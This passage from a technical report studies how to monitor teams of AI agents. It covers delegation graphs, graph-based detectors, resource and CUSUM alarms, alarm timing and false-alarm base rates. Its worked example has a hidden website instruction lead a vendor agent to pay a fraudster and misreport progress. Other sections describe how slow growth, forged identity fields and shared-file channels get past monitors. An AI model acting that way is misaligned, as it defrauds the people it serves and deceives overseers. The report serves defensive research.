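| Excess permissions | Permissions granted minus those the task needs | Misuse of borrowed access | One standard role for many tasks |

*Agent System Operations* (Wang et al.) describes agents that keep delegating to subagents until the chain reaches a depth limit or runs out of time. In the delegation graph, this appears as one long chain if the monitor gives every new subagent its own identifier, or as a loop from "researcher" back to "researcher" if it names agents by role.

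Excess permissions are the hardest feature to measure, because companies rarely write down what each task needs. A monitor can estimate this from the permissions agents used in earlier tasks of the same kind, but then a permission that a task needs only once a year will look unnecessary.

Delegation can give an attacker indirect access to an agent's permissions. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) points out that an attacker can manipulate one agent into performing privileged operations on another's behalf. Honest mistakes can also pass between agents. If one agent takes the wrong user's number from a conversation, the next may fetch the wrong person's accounts because it lacks the context to notice the error. The paper's catalogue of threats began as about 1,700 entries that a language model generated and an expert then reviewed, so it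 describes what could go wrong but gives little evidence of how often it does.

### Four agents and two new edges

Suppose the company splits the invoice agent's work among four agents. The invoice agent coordinates. The vendor agent checks vendors and reads their websites, the registry agent searches the public company register, and the payment agent sends money.

In an ordinary session, the invoice agent asks the vendor agent to check the vendor, and the vendor agent asks the registry agent for the company's entry. The invoice agent then asks the payment agent to pay.

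In a tampered session, the vendor's website contains a hidden instruction. The vendor agent follows it and asks the payment agent to pay a fraudster. The vendor agent then tells the invoice agent that the payment is done and only the registry search is missing, so the invoice agent itself requests the search.

| Agent | Hands over to (ordinary) | Hands over to (tampered) | Handovers made, both sessions | Handovers received, both sessions |
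| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice | Vendor, payment | Vendor, registry | 2 | 0 |
| Vendor | Registry | Payment | 1 | 1 |
| Registry | None | None | 0 | 1 |
| Payment | None | None | 0 | 1 |

Every agent's counts are normal. The delegation graph also has its usual three subagents and depth of two, with no cycles or repeats. Only the new edges are unusual, and the one from the vendor agent to the payment agent is dangerous because it connects an agent that reads text from strangers to one that can send money.

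With four agents, a list of known edges would be enough to catch this. It would fail if the vendor agent had sometimes asked for a one-cent payment to test a new account, because the edge would then already be on the list. The monitor could store whole paths instead. A test payment might start with a clerk's request to register a vendor, so the path from invoice to vendor to payment would still be new. As with sequences of tool calls, though, longer paths are more likely to be new even when they are harmless.

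### Edges that a model cannot rebuild

In a large team whose members change, most pairs of agents have little history. A graph autoencoder can help because it learns which kinds of agents tend to work together. It tries to rebuild each agent's attributes and connections, and it can score agent i by the combined error,

s_i = α‖x_i − x̂_i‖ + (1 − α)‖a_i − â_i‖,

where x_i holds the agent's attributes, such as an embedding of its messages, and a_i holds a one for each agent it hands work to and a zero for every other agent. The hats mark the rebuilt versions, and α sets the balance between attributes and connections.

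For an ordinary session, a trained model might reconstruct the vendor agent's edge to registry as 0.95 and its edge to payment as 0.05. The true values are 1 and 0, so the second term's error is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. For the tampered session, the model might still produce values close to the usual pattern, such as 0.9 and 0.1. The true values are now 0 and 1, so the error is about 1.27. The errors of individual entries also show which edge is responsible.

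DOMINANT (Ding et al., 2019), a method for networks in general, scores nodes by this kind of joint error. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) adapts the idea to agents that debate a question over several rounds. Each agent gets a new node in every round, with an embedding of its answer as the attribute. Edges run from each node to the next-round nodes of the agents that read its answer. GUARDIAN reconstructs the latest round using the earlier ones, removes the agent with the highest score and lets the rest continue. It trains on the debate itself and needs no labels.

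In one debate among four agents over a mathematics problem, GUARDIAN removed a malicious agent and then one that had made up part of its answer, and the remaining two agreed on the correct result. Across 100 such problems, with one malicious agent among four running on GPT-3.5-turbo, GUARDIAN raised accuracy from 32.3 percent to 52.2 percent, while DyLAN, a method that selects team members during the debate, reached 43.6 percent. With GPT-4o, GUARDIAN's lead over DyLAN shrank to 1.8 percentage points.

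Zhou and colleagues also report how often the removed agent was at fault, a rate that gives more weight to early rounds. It ranged from 67 to 95 percent across tasks and kinds of error. The table shows the rates with one malicious agent.

| Task | Removed agent at fault | Final answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking factual claims | 92.6% | 33.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 85.9% | 52.2% |
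| General knowledge | 84.0% | 57.3% |
| Biographies | 72.3% | 88.4% |

The detection rate is higher when the team's answers are worse, including in the tests with spontaneous errors and with corrupted messages. A likely reason is that when most agents are wrong, removing any of them tends to count as a success. The rate also excludes debates without faulty agents, where removing the highest-scoring agent is always a mistake.

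The agents in GUARDIAN all had the same role, and the attacks changed what the agents wrote rather than which agents could contact each other. The results are therefore evidence about detecting unusual answers in a debate, but only weak evidence about detecting a new connection like the one from the vendor agent to the payment agent.

### Labels, artificial anomalies and an overseer

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a graph neural network on labelled attacks. The network takes as input embeddings of what each agent has written and of the messages sent along each edge between agents. After every round, it estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. The system then cuts the outgoing edges of flagged agents, so they can still receive messages but can't send them to other agents.

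In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents answered common-sense questions and all communicated through a central agent. At the start, 29 percent of the agents gave wrong or malicious answers. After three rounds with attackers in the team, the share was 49 percent without G-Safeguard and 29 percent with it. The G-Safeguard network was trained on teams of eight agents but also worked on larger ones. In a team of 65, it reduced the share of misbehaving agents after three rounds from 51 to 12 percent.

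G-Safeguard did worse against attacks through tools on teams running Claude 3.5 Haiku. In all four team layouts, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it. In the layout with a central agent, 25 percent misbehaved with it and 17 percent without it. This may be partly because the training conversations all came from GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. That delay is tolerable if the result is a wrong answer in a debate, but it may be too long if an agent is making a payment.

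A company without labelled attacks could create artificial ones. Ma and colleagues describe BlindGuard, which distorts the features of normal agents and learns to tell the distorted versions from the originals. This works to the extent that real attacks resemble the distortions, and random changes to an embedding may have little in common with a well-written request to pay the wrong account.

SentinelAgent uses a language model as overseer, which could in principle recognise that a vendor check gives no reason to send money, even without a history of the team. But an overseer can also do damage. Zhou and colleagues tested a simple overseer called Inspector, which they warned about malicious agents and told to rewrite responses containing deliberate errors. On general-knowledge questions, a GPT-4o team with one malicious member was right 70.2 percent of the time without any defence and 38.6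 percent of the time with Inspector, which presumably rewrote many correct answers. On mathematics with GPT-3.5-turbo, Inspector raised accuracy from 32.3 to 41.5 percent. A more careful prompt might do better, but an overseer that can rewrite messages needs testing on harmless ones too.

### Graph methods on MAADBench

MAADBench, the escape-room benchmark, lets readers compare three of these methods on the same wrong actions. The last three columns show recall when one error led to others, a case discussed in the next part.

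| Method | Training data | AUROC | First faulty step | Middle steps | Last faulty step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlindGuard | Normal, artificial anomalies | 0.415 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| DOMINANT | Normal only | 0.702 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| G-Safeguard | Normal, a few labelled anomalies | 0.797 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| G-Safeguard | Fully labelled | 0.834 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
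| XGBoost (no graph) | Fully labelled | 0.878 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Average of 25 methods | | | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

BlindGuard did worse than chance because it tended to score wrong actions as more normal than correct ones. Reversing its scores would give 0.585, but nobody could know to reverse them without labels. G-Safeguard did much better, and came close to its best score with only a few labelled anomalies. XGBoost did better still without using a graph, so the labels evidently helped more than the graph did.

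DOMINANT's score of 0.702 is less useful than it appears. Ma and colleagues also had each detector flag about as many actions as were wrong, which makes precision and recall equal. On both measures, DOMINANT scored 27 percent, the isolation forest 28 percent and random flagging 18 percent. DOMINANT's advantage over the isolation forest comes from actions lower in the ranking, which a monitor would rarely flag.

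The benchmark gives graph methods little information for detecting errors. Ma and colleagues drew an edge whenever one agent acted after another, and described each node by the agent's standing instructions. The agents follow a nearly fixed sequence of roles, so the pattern of edges barely changes between runs, and an agent's instructions stay the same when it makes a mistake. Only the text and call durations attached to the edges can reveal an error. The methods might rank very differently in a test with hijacked handovers and unusual permissions.

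### Finding the step that caused the failure

In MAADBench, an early mistake such as picking a fake clue often spreads to later steps. Ma and colleagues measured recall separately for the first, middle and last wrong actions in puzzles that had several. On average, the detectors flagged 29 percent of the first wrong actions and 47 percent of the middle ones.

The first alarm often fails to identify the source of an error. Assuming for simplicity that a detector flags each step independently at the average rates, it raises at least one alarm in 73 percent of chains of three faulty steps, but the first alarm falls on the original error in only 29 percent. In the other 44 percent, an analyst who blames the first flagged agent blames one that was working with bad input, and cutting off that agent would leave the source of the error active.

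Position only partly explains the low recall on first steps. Recall on first steps was at most 0.04 lower than on the same kinds of action overall, while recall on middle steps was up to 0.12 higher. Some kinds of action are also easier to flag, and these occur more often in the middle of a chain.

This probably also explains DOMINANT's 0.53 on first steps, the best result of any method. It flagged only 2 percent of last steps, so it seems to have been more likely to flag the kinds of action that tend to come early, whether or not they were wrong.

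A delegation graph can still help after the alarm, because an analyst who follows its edges backwards from the flagged agent needs to check only the agents whose work reached it. In the tampered session, the analyst would trace an alarm on the payment back to the vendor agent, and from there to the website that agent read.

### One agent among two hundred

Companies that run many agents often monitor averages across all of them, which can hide a change in a single agent. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each making 50 tool calls a day, and 2 percent of calls fail. One agent then starts to fail on 20 percent of its calls because an attacker is making it try tools it has no permission to use. The average failure rate across all agents rises from 2 to 2.09 percent. That rise would be hard to notice because the average already varies by about 0.14 percentage points from day to day by chance.

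The change is obvious in that agent's own record, which normally shows about one failed call a day and now shows ten. But monitoring each agent separately creates 200 chances of a false alarm every day. An alarm set at four failed calls a day would go off for three or four healthy agents daily, while one set at five would go off falsely about twice every three days.

Dashboards can hide a change in other ways too. According to Nguyen and colleagues, some display file reads and database writes with equal prominence, and no single view shows the whole chain of tool calls when it crosses from one agent to another. An operator could look at the vendor agent's page and then the payment agent's page without learning that one agent had triggered the other.

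### Missing messages and missing users

The graph contains only the handovers that a program records. Suppose the vendor agent writes a fraudster's account number into the shared vendor register, and the payment agent reads it the next day. The vendor agent has influenced the payment, but the graph has no edge between the two agents. Shared memory creates the same gap, and Nguyen and colleagues list poisoned entries in shared databases among the threats to teams of agents. Two agents could also communicate through calendar entries, code comments or an outside website.

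A monitor can infer some of these edges from the operating system's records, for example when one agent writes a file and another later reads it. However, ten agents that all use one folder could produce edges between all 90 ordered pairs, and after that no edge among them would be new. Comparing the text that one agent wrote with what another used would rule out some of these edges, but it requires access to the content and fails if an agent rewords the message.

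The logs may also omit the user who started the task. Suppose the task was started by a clerk who may approve payments of up to 1,000 euros, and the payment agent may send up to 50,000. If the vendor agent requests 8,000 euros under its own account, the payment agent's log shows a permitted request from a known agent. The log reveals the violation only if it also names the clerk. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang and colleagues count such errors in passing on authorisation among the security anomalies of agent teams.

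Losing the user's identity also splits the graph. The payment then appears to start with the vendor agent, its depth falls from two to one, and the unusual path from invoice to vendor to payment disappears. To prevent this, every handover has to carry the user's identity and an identifier for the whole task. The software around the agents should attach these fields, because a hijacked agent that fills them in itself can enter another user's name.

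## Resource spikes, loops and the time of the alarm

A monitor can also measure an agent's resource use, whatever the agent is doing. It can get token counts, calls per minute, retries, run time, memory and cost from default traces or the operating system, without access to the text.

### What resource use reveals

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tools or handovers without an effective stopping condition. In one open-source project, the code kept calling the model until the model stopped requesting tools, and nothing else could end the loop. Each web search added text to the conversation, which then went back to the model. Hou and colleagues searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects with an automated tool and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them. Most agent frameworks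 let developers limit the number of rounds, but developers may omit the limit or place it where it doesn't cover the loop.

Tokens rise faster than calls in a loop because the agent usually sends the whole history to the model each time. If the first model call reads s tokens and each round adds r more, n rounds read

n·s + r·n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. With s = 3,000 and r = 500, eight rounds read 38,000 tokens and 60 rounds read 1,065,000. The number of rounds grows 7.5-fold and the number of tokens 28-fold.

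Retry storms show up as repeated calls with errors, and runaway delegation as many subagents consuming tokens at once. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents both in a catalogue of 63 confirmed budget overruns and 47 related entries, such as requests for missing spending limits, from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. Retry loops account for 27 of the 110 entries, growing context for 13 and delegation for 11, though a second reviewer agreed only moderately with this grouping. One user lost about 2,150 dollars. In another case, the excess use came from the component that observed the agent, which read up to two million tokens in a single call. Khan found no overrun that was stopped before a user had paid for it, but people rarely file bug reports about overruns that didn't cost them money.

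Bulk extraction raises the number of calls to one tool and the total length of its responses, as when the invoice agent looks up forty vendors. Memory and processor time are harder to interpret. *AgentCgroup* (2026) notes that a compiler may need gigabytes of memory while a simple file read needs very little. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), peak memory was 9 to 156 megabytes for coding tasks, 13 gigabytes for web search and 99 gigabytes for answering questions from a large document index, so no single memory limit suits all agents. *AgentLens* (2026) found that bursts of activity on the agent's machine occur mostly during tool calls, which suggests recording resource use per call. A processor that stays busy between calls may then indicate a program the agent left running, such as a cryptocurrency miner.

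### Why the batch stands out and the fraud does not

Session B, the month-end batch, raises an alarm because it involves more work. It takes 60 calls instead of eight and, under the assumptions above, 28 times as many tokens. Its call rate is normal, though, at 11.6 per minute (60 calls in 310 seconds) compared with 12 in session A. It also needs only six calls per invoice. A monitor that divides calls by payments would therefore rate B as slightly more efficient than normal, but it would give the same rating to a hijacked agent that pays ten forged invoices.

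Resource monitoring is suited to detecting harm that requires a lot of work, but much of the worst harm doesn't. Session C, the payment to a fraudster, uses no more resources than an ordinary run because the agent was going to pay an invoice anyway. Session D needs only one additional call. Deleting a database or changing a password can use just as few resources.

High resource use is also weak evidence of failure. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight language models four times each on 500 coding tasks. With the same model and task, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and could use up to 30 times as many. Accuracy rose slightly from the lowest-usage run to the next-lowest and then levelled off. The high-usage runs contained more repeated views and edits of the same file, so a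 count of repeats may be more informative than the token total. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found a similar spread across ten identical trials, with the highest input-token count typically 2.5 times the lowest.

### Fixed limits, bands and seasons

The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as 100 calls per session. It needs no history and can stop a loop automatically, but it has to measure the right thing. Khan ran a retry loop under a cap of 0.54 cents. Limits on the number of rounds did not reliably keep spending under the cap, and overshoots reached 1,395 percent of it. Tools that tracked cost checked it only after each call, so they let one excessive call through. When several subagents drew on one budget at the same time, they overspent in all 30 runs, because each could check the balance before the others had recorded their spending. A counter that only one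 subagent could use at a time prevented the overspending.

*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) puts the budget at the gateway, which reserves tokens before a model call, records actual consumption afterwards and returns the remainder. Tool calls that use no tokens have separate limits on their number, duration and result size. Such a budget can limit the resources a loop consumes even if no detector flags it.

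A standard-deviation band adapts the limit to an agent's history. For a metric with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an upper limit might be μ + 3σ. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends this approach. It advises collecting two to four weeks of history, then issuing warnings at two standard deviations and critical alerts at three. It also suggests starting limits of five times the average tokens per session, three times the usual rate of tool calls, a doubling of memory storage within an hour and twice the average cost of a multi-agent workflow. Session B would exceed the token limit but not the call-rate limit. AWS offers no measurements of how many problems its recommended settings catch or how many false alarms they cause.

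Bands also depend on which sessions are in the history. Suppose 499 past sessions averaged eight calls with a standard deviation of 1. The three-sigma limit is then 11. Adding one session with a batch of 60 calls raises the standard deviation to 2.5 and the limit to almost 16, so one harmless batch makes the monitor less sensitive to everything else.

A seasonal baseline compares each value with what is usual for that time, so it could avoid flagging a month-end batch like session B. But the anomaly detection in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, would probably not learn this pattern. According to AWS, it models hourly, daily and weekly patterns from up to two weeks of data, which contain at most one month-end. A company could build its own monthly baseline, but a year of data would provide only twelve examples. An attacker who knows the schedule could also copy data on the last working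 day, when heavy use is normal.

### The cumulative-sum test

All of these rules examine one value at a time, so they can miss a small change that lasts. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up deviations instead:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k).

Here x_t is the new value, m is the normal mean and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so low values during a long quiet period do not hide a later rise. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a chosen level.

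Suppose the invoice agent normally makes 8 vendor lookups a day that lead to no payment, with a standard deviation of 2. Someone then starts slowly copying the vendor list, and the daily count rises to 10, 11, 11 and 12. The table uses k = 1 and an alarm level of 6.

| Day | Lookups (x) | x − m − k | Cumulative sum (S) | Above 6? | Above three-sigma limit of 14? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
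| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 3 | No | No |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 5 | No | No |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 8 | Yes | No |

The cumulative sum test raises an alarm on the fourth day, while the three-sigma limit does not. The test is faster partly because it raises alarms more readily. If daily counts are independent and normally distributed, it raises a false alarm about every 120 days, compared with about every 740 for the three-sigma limit. Raising the test's alarm level from 6 to about 9.5 makes its false alarms as rare as those of the three-sigma limit, and it then raises the alarm on the fifth day if that day has 12 lookups.

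The cumulative-sum test keeps its advantage under such matched conditions. According to the software company SigmaXL, it takes an average of 9.93 values to signal a lasting shift of one standard deviation, compared with 43.89 for a chart that checks single values. An exponentially weighted moving average also detects small shifts. It adds a fraction λ of the newest value to 1 − λ of the previous average, so old deviations fade gradually, as JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* explains. Running several such tests side by side produces more false alarms.

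### Baselines that absorb slow growth

The cumulative sum works in this example because m stays at 8. In practice, companies often update the baseline as an agent's normal work changes. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually make every day look anomalous. It recommends weekly updates for agents under active development and monthly or less frequent updates for stable agents.

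The same updates can hide an attack. Suppose lookups without a payment start at 8 a day and rise by 0.5 every day. One monitor keeps its original limit of 14 a day. Another sets its limit at 6, or three standard deviations, above the average of the previous 14 days.

| Day | Lookups | Fixed limit | Rolling average | Rolling limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 15 | 14 | 11.25 | 17.25 |
| 30 | 23 | 14 | 19.25 | 25.25 |
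| 60 | 38 | 14 | 34.25 | 40.25 |

The fixed limit raises an alarm on day 13. The rolling limit never does, because its average trails the current value by only 7.5 days of growth, or 3.75 lookups. After 60 days, the agent makes almost five times as many of these lookups as before, yet every day looks normal compared with the previous two weeks. A cumulative sum with the same rolling average would detect this growth, but with k = 1 it would miss anything slower than about 0.13 lookups a day.

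Sudden changes can enter the baseline too. According to AWS, spikes from the previous 14 days can appear in CloudWatch's band after the model retrains. Operators can exclude periods from training, but they first have to know which were abnormal. A company can reduce the risk by keeping an old baseline alongside the rolling one and asking someone to explain any difference. If the invoice agent's lookups have grown fivefold while the number of invoices has stayed the same, invoice volume doesn't explain the growth and someone needs to find out what does.

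### Detection and repair while an agent runs

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) used cumulative sums to detect failures while agents were still working. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step in three channels. The first is a numerical summary of the step's text, the second is the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and the third covers the tool used, the time taken, the output length and any errors. The deployment version leaves out time because it depends on the machine.

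The surprise is the difference between the predicted step and the actual one. The monitor keeps a separate cumulative sum of rescaled surprises for each channel, again with an allowance for ordinary variation, and raises an alarm when the largest sum exceeds a threshold. Dubey set this threshold using other healthy runs, so that about 5 percent of them would exceed it. Separate sums prevent a change in one small channel from being hidden by an average over all channels.

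The tests covered 2,823 runs with three kinds of agent software. The agents used small Qwen and Llama models or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most tasks involved research or simulated tools. (Dubey says in one passage that 770 runs used real tools and in another that all 2,823 did.) In many runs, Dubey deliberately introduced a failure. The table shows the range of detection rates across sets of runs.

| Failure | Detected |
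| --- | --- |
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Cascade of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Malformed tool result | 5–50% |
| Wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor was much better at detecting changes in behaviour than bad content. Adding nine features that compare results with queries and check their format raised overall detection of content problems from 28 to 59 percent. The monitor still could not detect a wrong but plausible number without an outside source, so it would also have difficulty with session C.

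False alarms exceeded the 5 percent target. In one comparison, the monitor caught 54 percent of failures but flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17 percent. Fixed checks did better on the same runs. Recomputing the agent's stated total from its tool results caught 60 percent of failures. Adding a check that the agent had made all required calls raised this to 96 percent, with no false alarms. These checks require someone to know what a correct run must contain.

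Dubey then tested repair on 55 failed runs that the fixed checks had flagged. The software returned each agent to its last information-gathering step and let it continue from there. Retrying alone fixed 16 percent of the runs. Retrying and telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45 percent, which raised task success across all 120 runs in the test from 52 to 73 percent. Giving the agent the details of the error, often including the correct total, fixed only 36 percent.

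The repair results are weak evidence of what happens after an anomaly alarm, because the fixed checks selected the runs and identified the errors. In a separate test with 25 runs, the behavioural monitor triggered the repairs. Retrying fixed four of the five cases with abrupt changes of goal, but no other kind of error. Runs stuck in loops did not recover, but they ended at step 10 instead of step 30. With the token counts assumed earlier, a run that stops at step 10 uses 52,500 input tokens instead of 307,500.

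A cumulative sum also needs time to accumulate evidence. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler one that has no memory of earlier steps. The monitor with memory detected 40 percentage points more failures when at least nine steps remained after the failure began, but only 9 points more when three or fewer remained. On AFTraj-2K, an outside collection of agent runs, 61 percent of failed runs ended within three steps of the error. The monitor's AUROC there was 0.745, but it caught only 4.8 percent of failures at the threshold meant to give 5 percent false alarms.

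### Measuring whether an alarm comes in time

Recall does not reflect such delays, because an alarm counts as correct even if it comes after the harm is done. *StepShield* (Felicia, Eniolade and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures when a detector responds. It calls a session rogue if the agent departs from its task to do something unauthorised. Let s_r be the first rogue step and s_d the step the detector flags.

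The early intervention rate is the share of detected rogue sessions in which

s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + 3.

The intervention gap is the average of s_d − s_r. A positive gap means the alarm is late, and a negative one means the detector flagged something before the violation began. A third measure, tokens saved, is the share of tokens, counted from the first rogue step onward, in steps the alarm can still block. It treats all tokens equally, so a harmless paragraph can count for more than a short command that deletes a database.

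For the main test, language models generated 108 rogue and 108 harmless sessions of a coding agent. Each detector read the steps in order and checked every proposed action before it ran. StaticGuard searches for 847 text patterns, ConstraintGuard enforces written rules, and LLMJudge uses GPT-4.1-mini to assess each step. HybridGuard uses the language model only when the patterns give an uncertain result.

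| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Early intervention rate | Mean gap (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StaticGuard | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | −5.0 |
| ConstraintGuard | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | −5.3 |
| LLMJudge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | −0.4 |
| HybridGuard | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | −2.7 |

StaticGuard's recall looks respectable, but it mostly reacted to harmless code before the violation, and it stopped most harmless sessions for the same reason. LLMJudge usually flagged the first rogue step itself. Flagging every session at a random step would give an early intervention rate of 24 percent. This rate leaves out missed sessions, so a detector that catches very few can still score well. Multiplying the rate by recall corrects for this and gives 85 percent for LLMJudge.

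The numbers may not carry over to real agents. Felicia and colleagues generated a second set of 1,278 sessions from the templates they had used to develop the patterns. On that set, LLMJudge's false-positive rate was 36.4 percent and StaticGuard's was 18.6 percent, the reverse of their order on the first set. They also did not test any anomaly detector, so the results show why timing matters but not how quickly an isolation forest or a cumulative sum would respond.

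An alarm raised within three steps can still come far too late. In session C, the payment is the sixth of eight calls. An alarm on the eighth call counts as early intervention, even though the money has already left the account. The share of detections that count as early also depends heavily on the window chosen. Of the rogue sessions LLMJudge detected in the second set, it flagged 34 percent within one step, 59 percent within three and 91 percent within ten.

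To stop a payment, a monitor has to receive the proposed call, evaluate it and be able to block it before it goes out. This adds a delay to each step. With five earlier steps as context, LLMJudge took about 0.7 seconds per step, which would add almost six seconds to the invoice agent's 40-second session. An audit after the session can take longer and use the complete trace, but the response to it can only limit the damage, for example by asking the bank to recall the money or revoking the agent's access. Some monitoring services, including one from Google, also analyse sessions after a delay.

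How much a late alarm matters depends on how the harm builds up. A loop does a little damage with each round, so an alarm after ten rounds still prevents most of the damage, but a fraudulent payment does all its damage in one call. The invoice agent's monitor can therefore count vendor lookups as they run, but it needs to check the account number before it releases a payment.

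## False alarms when attacks are rare

When a monitor holds a payment until someone has checked it, every false alarm makes work for that person. The third premise of the argument for anomaly monitoring is that false alarms are few enough for people to review. Whether that is true depends on how often the detector flags harmless sessions and on how rare harmful sessions are.

### From error rates to precision

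Suppose a share p of N sessions is bad, and a detector has recall R and false-positive rate F. It then flags pRN bad sessions and (1 − p)FN harmless ones. N cancels out, so the share of flagged sessions that are bad is

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

If 20 of 1,000 sessions are attacked, a detector that catches 80% of attacked sessions (R = 0.80) and flags 20% of harmless ones (F = 0.20) will flag 16 attacked sessions and 196 harmless ones. Its precision is 16/212, or about 0.075, so a reviewer has to read about 13 alarms to find one attack.

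For half of the alarms to be right, pR must equal (1 − p)F. The false-positive rate F would then be 0.016/0.98, or about 1.6 percent, which is less than a twelfth of its current value. Better recall would help very little, because even if the detector caught all 20 attacks at the current false-positive rate, precision would be only 9 percent.

The table shows precision for a recall of 0.80.

| Share of bad sessions | F = 20% | F = 5% | F = 1% | F = 0.1% |
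| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 90% | 99% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 25% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 7.4% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

The last row might describe the invoice agent, which at 500 sessions a day would face one attack every twenty working days. With F at 1 percent, the staff would read about 100 false alarms in that time, and there is an 80 percent chance that the attack would also raise an alarm. Five alarms a day may be manageable, but after months of almost only false alarms, a reviewer could easily dismiss a real one.

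### The base rate in intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the same formula to computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare a condition is when interpreting a positive test. In the paper's medical example, a test is 99 percent accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

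Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers that produce a million audit records a day. Each day there are two intrusions, which affect ten records each. If ten records make up one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises one false alarm per 100,000 events, two thirds of its alarms are correct. If it raises one false alarm per 1,000 events, the security officer gets 100 false alarms a day and precision drops to 2 percent.

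He doubted that even a precision of one half would be enough. He found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but research on plant operators, such as those in power stations and paper mills, suggested to him that most security staff would no longer trust a detector at that precision. The two anomaly detectors for which he had suitable results both had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than his scenario allows.

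Axelsson's figures are rates per event, so the number of false alarms depends heavily on what counts as an event. The invoice agent makes about 4,000 calls a day across 500 sessions. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a detector that scores sessions raises five false alarms a day, while one that scores calls raises about 40. He also acknowledged that an intruder posing as a legitimate user may leave traces in far more than ten records, which would make the bad events less rare.

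### Tests with far more attacks than real use

Researchers rarely test agent monitors at low attack rates. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces. They found these evaluations through targeted searches up to September 2026. In the test sets that contained both normal samples and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a measure that does not depend on a single threshold, such as the AUROC.

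They then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, the synthetic sessions described earlier, and on recorded AgentDojo runs by five language models. They set each threshold at the score that 80 percent of the attacked training sessions reached. Choosing thresholds on the test data would have made the results look better than a company could achieve, because a company has to set its threshold in advance. They measured recall and the false-positive rate on the AgentDrift test set, which had 831 attacked and 825 harmless sessions, and then used the formula to calculate precision at lower attack rates.

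| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks | Alarms per 1,000 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, ten metadata features | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Logistic regression, with tool counts added | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Recurrent network, with the order of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Logistic regression, words of the full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0 of 825 | At least 77% | 15 |

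The second detector has a respectable AUROC of 0.879 but raises 12 false alarms for every true one. At 500 sessions a day, it would produce about 100 alarms, which would take more than eight hours to check at five minutes each. The third detector's AUROC is only 0.057 higher, but its precision is three times as high because it flags far fewer harmless sessions. However, it misses more attacks than its threshold was meant to allow.

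The fourth detector raised no false alarms among 825 harmless sessions, but it benefits from wording that the data generator left in the sessions, and it did no better than chance when Abbasi and colleagues applied it to AgentDojo. The test is also too small to rule out a true false-positive rate of about 0.4 percent. That rate is low enough when 2 percent of sessions are attacked, but when 0.1 percent are, precision could be only about 15 percent.

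A company with one attack in 10,000 sessions needs a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.008 percent for half of its alarms to be right, assuming a recall of 0.80. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low, the company would have to run the detector on about 37,500 independent harmless sessions without a false alarm. The invoice agent would take 75 working days to produce that many sessions.

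The realistic attack rate is open to dispute. Felicia and colleagues calculated a precision of 60 percent for LLMJudge, the best detector in their StepShield tests, at a base rate they call realistic: 8.1 percent, or about one rogue session in twelve. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, the same recall and false-positive rate give a precision of 1.7 percent.

### Some harmless sessions are harder than others

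A single false-positive rate hides differences between kinds of harmless session. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression with tool counts flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7 percent of the hard ones. With the same detector and threshold and a 2 percent attack rate, precision was 0.117 when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, 0.076 with the benchmark's own mix and 0.039 when all were hard. The month-end batch in session B is a hard case for a monitor that counts calls, so the invoice agent's false-positive rate under such a monitor would be much higher on the last working day than its monthly average.

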